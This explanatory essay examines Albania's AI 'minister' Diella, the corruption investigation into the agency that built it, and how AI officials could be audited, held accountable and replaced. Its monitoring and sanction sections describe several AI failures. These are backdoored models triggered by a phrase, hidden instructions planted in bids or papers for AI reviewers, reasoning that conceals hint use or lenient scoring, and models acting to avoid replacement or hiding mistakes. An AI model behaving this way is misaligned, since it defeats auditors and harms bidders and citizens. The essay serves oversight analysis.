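Albania has tried to bring an AI system into its government, where politicians, contractors and prosecutors have a say in what it can do and who can watch it. In an experiment, researchers make those decisions. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, which he called the world's first AI government minister. Its job would be to keep corruption out of public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. Three months later, the heads of the agency that had built Diella were under house arrest on suspicion of helping to rig tenders.

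### From chatbot to minister

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs e-Albania, the website through which Albanians obtain official documents and use hundreds of government services. AKSHI launched Diella, whose name means "sun", as a chatbot in January 2025. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the agency used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

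Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to reduce corruption first. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* describes tenders as one of the country's main channels for nepotism and money laundering. Rama planned to make tenders fully transparent and free of corruption, though it was unclear how much human oversight Diella would have.

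The appointment was modest on paper, because the president's decree of September 15, 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to Top Channel's *Ministrja Diella mbetet pjesë e qeverisë, Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e opozitës* (2026). In parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

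Charter 97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister* (2026) reports that Diella's avatar claimed in a speech to parliament to have "no personal ambitions or interests", only data, knowledge and algorithms for serving citizens impartially. The claim is easy to believe if it means that Diella has no debts, no children and no retirement to plan for. Hegel thought a salary would free officials from private want, but Diella has no such want even without a salary.

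### The investigation of the agency

On December 16, 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that decided in advance which companies would win the agency's contracts. They say members used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals, and that some businessmen helped by issuing false invoices and entering tenders they did not mean to win. Rama said he would not judge the case until the investigation was over.

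IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes more details, published in August 2026 by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

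These are accusations. At that point prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two company owners, but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella or that Diella did anything wrong.

In late August, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of leading the scheme. The director has since left the post. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that the High Court replaced the director's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month. The former director was still reporting to prosecutors on November 17, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

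### What Diella does, and what the government plans

According to Charter 97, a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with later reports. In August 2026, Rama was still saying that Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and the government had not fully explained how.

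In November 2026 the government presented a new model in which a central purchasing body would buy for the ministries. AI would support every stage, but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama said the government was ready to start work on the new electronic system. Companies would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding, because Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the setting of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

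A tender's specifications may matter more than the evaluation of bids. If a tender for printers requires a feature that only one brand has, even an honest evaluator will reject all the others. A system that only scored bids would make a rigged tender look fair.

Rama argued that Albanian procurement was better than its reputation. Contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the previous year. In 2025 only 23 percent of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. But this measure treats a tender with one real bidder and one sham bidder as competitive, and prosecutors allege sham bidding, among other offenses, at AKSHI. An AI system that learned from past tenders to treat a second bid as a sign of competition would make the same mistake.

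The Constitutional Court has also limited Diella's legal status. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked it to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister, and on October 8, 2026 it rejected the request by a majority. The decision, reproduced in Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026), holds that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. The court found that the decrees placed a duty on Rama but did not create a new power or structure, and that despite their wording Diella was not a constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review. Diella therefore remains in the government, but in law it is a tool for which Rama is responsible.

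### Whose interests remain

Even if Diella has no interests and eventually does everything Rama has promised, the people who build, instruct and supply it will still have interests of their own.

The builder decides how the system reads a bid and which records it can use. An engineer who wanted to help a particular company might not need to change the AI model. If Diella takes companies' tax records from a public register, changing a rival's record there is enough to disqualify it. AKSHI runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, so the accusations against its leaders would matter even if nobody there had worked on Diella.

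Whoever instructs the system can shape its results without breaking any rule. For example, a minister could tell it to give more weight to experience with government contracts, which sounds prudent but favors companies that already have them. A human procurement officer might have objected to the change or leaked it.

The model's supplier has a commercial interest in keeping the contract and selling more of the service. It can also change how the system behaves by replacing the model with a newer version. The supplier would also benefit if the model favored bids written with the supplier's own software, although tests have generally found such preferences to be small.

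Bidders also have an interest in influencing the AI. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive comments. A company could hide similar instructions in a bid without having to meet an official or pay a bribe.

Automation also changes how much a single act of corruption can achieve. If 50 officials each handle 40 tenders a year, bribing one of them affects at most 40 tenders. Someone who can alter a system that handles all 2,000 could influence every one. But a government can guard one system far more closely than it can watch 50 officials. Whether automation helps therefore depends largely on who can inspect the system, who answers for it and whether the government can do without it.

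### Monitoring

The Albanian government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. In one respect, this should be easier than auditing a human official, because a computer can record every input to an AI system, including instructions, while a minister can telephone a clerk and leave no trace. A useful log would include the documents the system read, its instructions at the time, the version of the model and the name of anyone who changed any of these.

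The log is much less useful if the agency under suspicion keeps it. Weber thought officials guarded their secrets to protect their power, and an agency with an AI system can also withhold details by saying they are the supplier's trade secrets. An outside auditor would need a separate copy that the agency could not edit.

An auditor can also test an AI system in ways that would not work on a person. For example, the auditor could submit the same bid under two company names and compare the scores. A human evaluator would notice the repetition, but a fresh copy of the system has no memory of the earlier bid. The auditor can therefore repeat the test until even rare favoritism is likely to appear. If the system wrongly favors a company in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

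(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test independently has a one in 500 chance of revealing the favoritism, there is a 37 percent chance that 500 tests will all miss it and a 5 percent chance that 1,500 tests will.

This assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Someone who deliberately corrupted the system would make it misbehave only in cases an auditor was unlikely to test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A procurement system could in principle react the same way to an unusual phrase in a favored company's bid. Tests without that phrase would not reveal the problem, however many were run. An auditor who reran actual past tenders would have a better chance of finding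 it, because some of them would contain the phrase.

Reading the system's stated reasons is not a dependable substitute. The AI judges that became more lenient when their scores had consequences for another model did not mention those consequences in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a similar result from test questions that included hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning acknowledged this only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to test this before relying on their stated reasons.

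Human officials also give reasons that are not their real ones, and nobody can rerun an official's decision with one fact changed. An AI administrator could therefore be easier to monitor than a person, provided the auditor has full access. But the government could grant that access selectively, and the public might then know less than it does now about how the government awards contracts.

### Sanction

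Many people object to AI officials because nobody can punish them. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his account, an accountable person has to explain their conduct to some forum, such as a court or parliament, which can question them and pass judgment, and they may then face consequences. From there, the argument against AI officials runs like this:

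1. Holding public power requires accountability.
2. Accountability requires that the person who decides can face consequences that matter to them.
3. A fine, dismissal or prison sentence does not matter to an AI system.
4. So an AI system should not hold public power.

The third premise is less certain than it looks. Developers use rewards in training to change how models behave, and in experiments some models have acted to avoid being replaced. But training is closer to repair than to punishment. Clerks become more careful when they hear that another clerk was jailed for taking bribes, whereas retraining one model doesn't change the others. A future system that did respond to threats might hide its mistakes, as people do.

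The second premise is open to a different objection. Punishment partly works by making dishonesty unprofitable, and an AI system without interests gains nothing by rigging a tender, so it needs no such deterrent. The people around the system still have something to gain. An engineer who could sell a hidden change affecting 2,000 tenders might make an enormous profit, and the chance of getting caught depends on whether the log can connect the change to that engineer. Better monitoring of the AI would therefore make it easier to deter people.

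Accountability also has purposes besides deterrence. A builder who wrongly loses a contract wants someone to admit the mistake and put it right, and may also feel that someone deserves blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for a machine's decisions. He reasoned that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer, and that it may be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for decisions they could neither predict nor control.

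A government can avoid some of this by assigning responsibility in advance. A minister who agrees beforehand to answer for the system's errors has little reason to complain when one occurs. Albania has roughly done this, since the decree makes Rama responsible for Diella and the court has ruled that AI cannot replace accountability. But voters judge a prime minister on the economy, the hospitals and everything else at once, so a bad decision on one road contract will hardly affect an election.

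The government's promise that humans will still make the decisions would put a responsible person closer to each contract, but how much this helps depends on what that person can do. An official who signs 200 evaluations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and would be blamed for errors without having had time to find them. The signature would be a better check if the official had time to read the bids, could reject the system's advice without a long justification, and sometimes did reject it.

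The right to appeal is more useful to a losing bidder than having a politician to blame. The accusations at AKSHI are evidence of its value. If prosecutors are right, members of the group went as far as kidnapping to stop appeals, which they probably would not have done if appeals never changed the result. An automated system that made tenders faster by making them harder to challenge would weaken that check.

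### Replacement

Software is usually much easier to replace than a tenured official. Agencies such as the US Department of Health and Human Services rarely dismiss tenured officials for poor performance. Software has no right to appeal its replacement and, unlike American postal workers, no union to lobby for that right. An agency that finds a fault in an AI system can return to an earlier version, or run a new version alongside the current one for a month and compare their decisions.

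AI officials are easy to copy, but every copy has the same faults. If one of 50 human officials misreads a new rule, the other 49 may notice. Fifty copies of the same model will probably all misread it, and a replacement from another company may make the same mistake if its developers trained it on similar material.

A supplier also becomes harder to replace once an agency has built its work around it. Suppose an agency pays €2 million a year for its system, and moving to an equally good rival at the same price would cost €6 million in new software, testing and disruption. If the agency plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge nearly €2 million a year extra before switching would save the agency money. The supplier would then be much like Niskanen's bureau, the only seller of something the government cannot do without. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal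 agencies to guard against this in their AI contracts, for example by making sure they could move their data and models elsewhere.

An agency that has let its staff go faces a worse problem, because it may no longer have anyone who can do the work or recognize when the system is doing it badly. Australia had an early version of this problem with Robodebt, a much simpler automated scheme that its welfare agency used from the mid-2010s to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The program often took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Staff had previously checked such cases with employers, but the new scheme left it largely to recipients to prove the program wrong. It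 soon opened about as many cases in a week as staff had handled in a year, so they could not simply have taken the work back. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

One precaution is to have people keep doing some of the work. If a trained officer can handle 40 tenders a year, five officers could handle a random 200 of the 2,000 without seeing the system's results. Comparing their decisions with the system's would show whether it was drifting, and the officers could train others if the government had to switch it off. But they would look like an unnecessary expense, and a government that had bought the system to save money would be tempted to cut them.

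The number of employees who could still do the work without each AI system, and how quickly they could take over, would show more about a government's dependence on AI than the number of systems it uses. A count of systems is a poor measure because it treats them all alike. In the US government's 2026 inventory of AI uses, for instance, a tool that summarizes meetings counts as much as one that helps decide who receives a benefit.

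### States that need fewer people

Dependence on AI officials could also change how a government treats its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Governments depend on taxes from people's work and need people to staff their offices and armies, so citizens can put pressure on them by striking, leaving or refusing to carry out orders, as well as by voting. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, a government would have less reason to respond to its citizens, who would also have fewer ways to put pressure on it. Elections might continue but matter less. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and nobody planned it.

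Imperial China offers some support for the first step. The Qing government tolerated gentry who profited from other people's taxes because it could not collect taxes in the countryside without local help. A dynasty with AI tax collectors could have done without the gentry, which poor farmers might have welcomed. But it would also have had less reason to care what anyone in the countryside thought of the tax. Officials whose cooperation a ruler needs can use that leverage to protect a privilege or to refuse an illegal order, and automating their work removes both possibilities.

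Governments that live on oil revenue are the nearest modern comparison, since they too can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. The comparison is less reassuring about AI, because oil states still need police officers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse.

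Albania is a long way from this. Its procurement system is still being planned, its courts have ruled on the AI minister's status, and human prosecutors are investigating the agency that built it. The government can still decide which of its procurement staff to keep.
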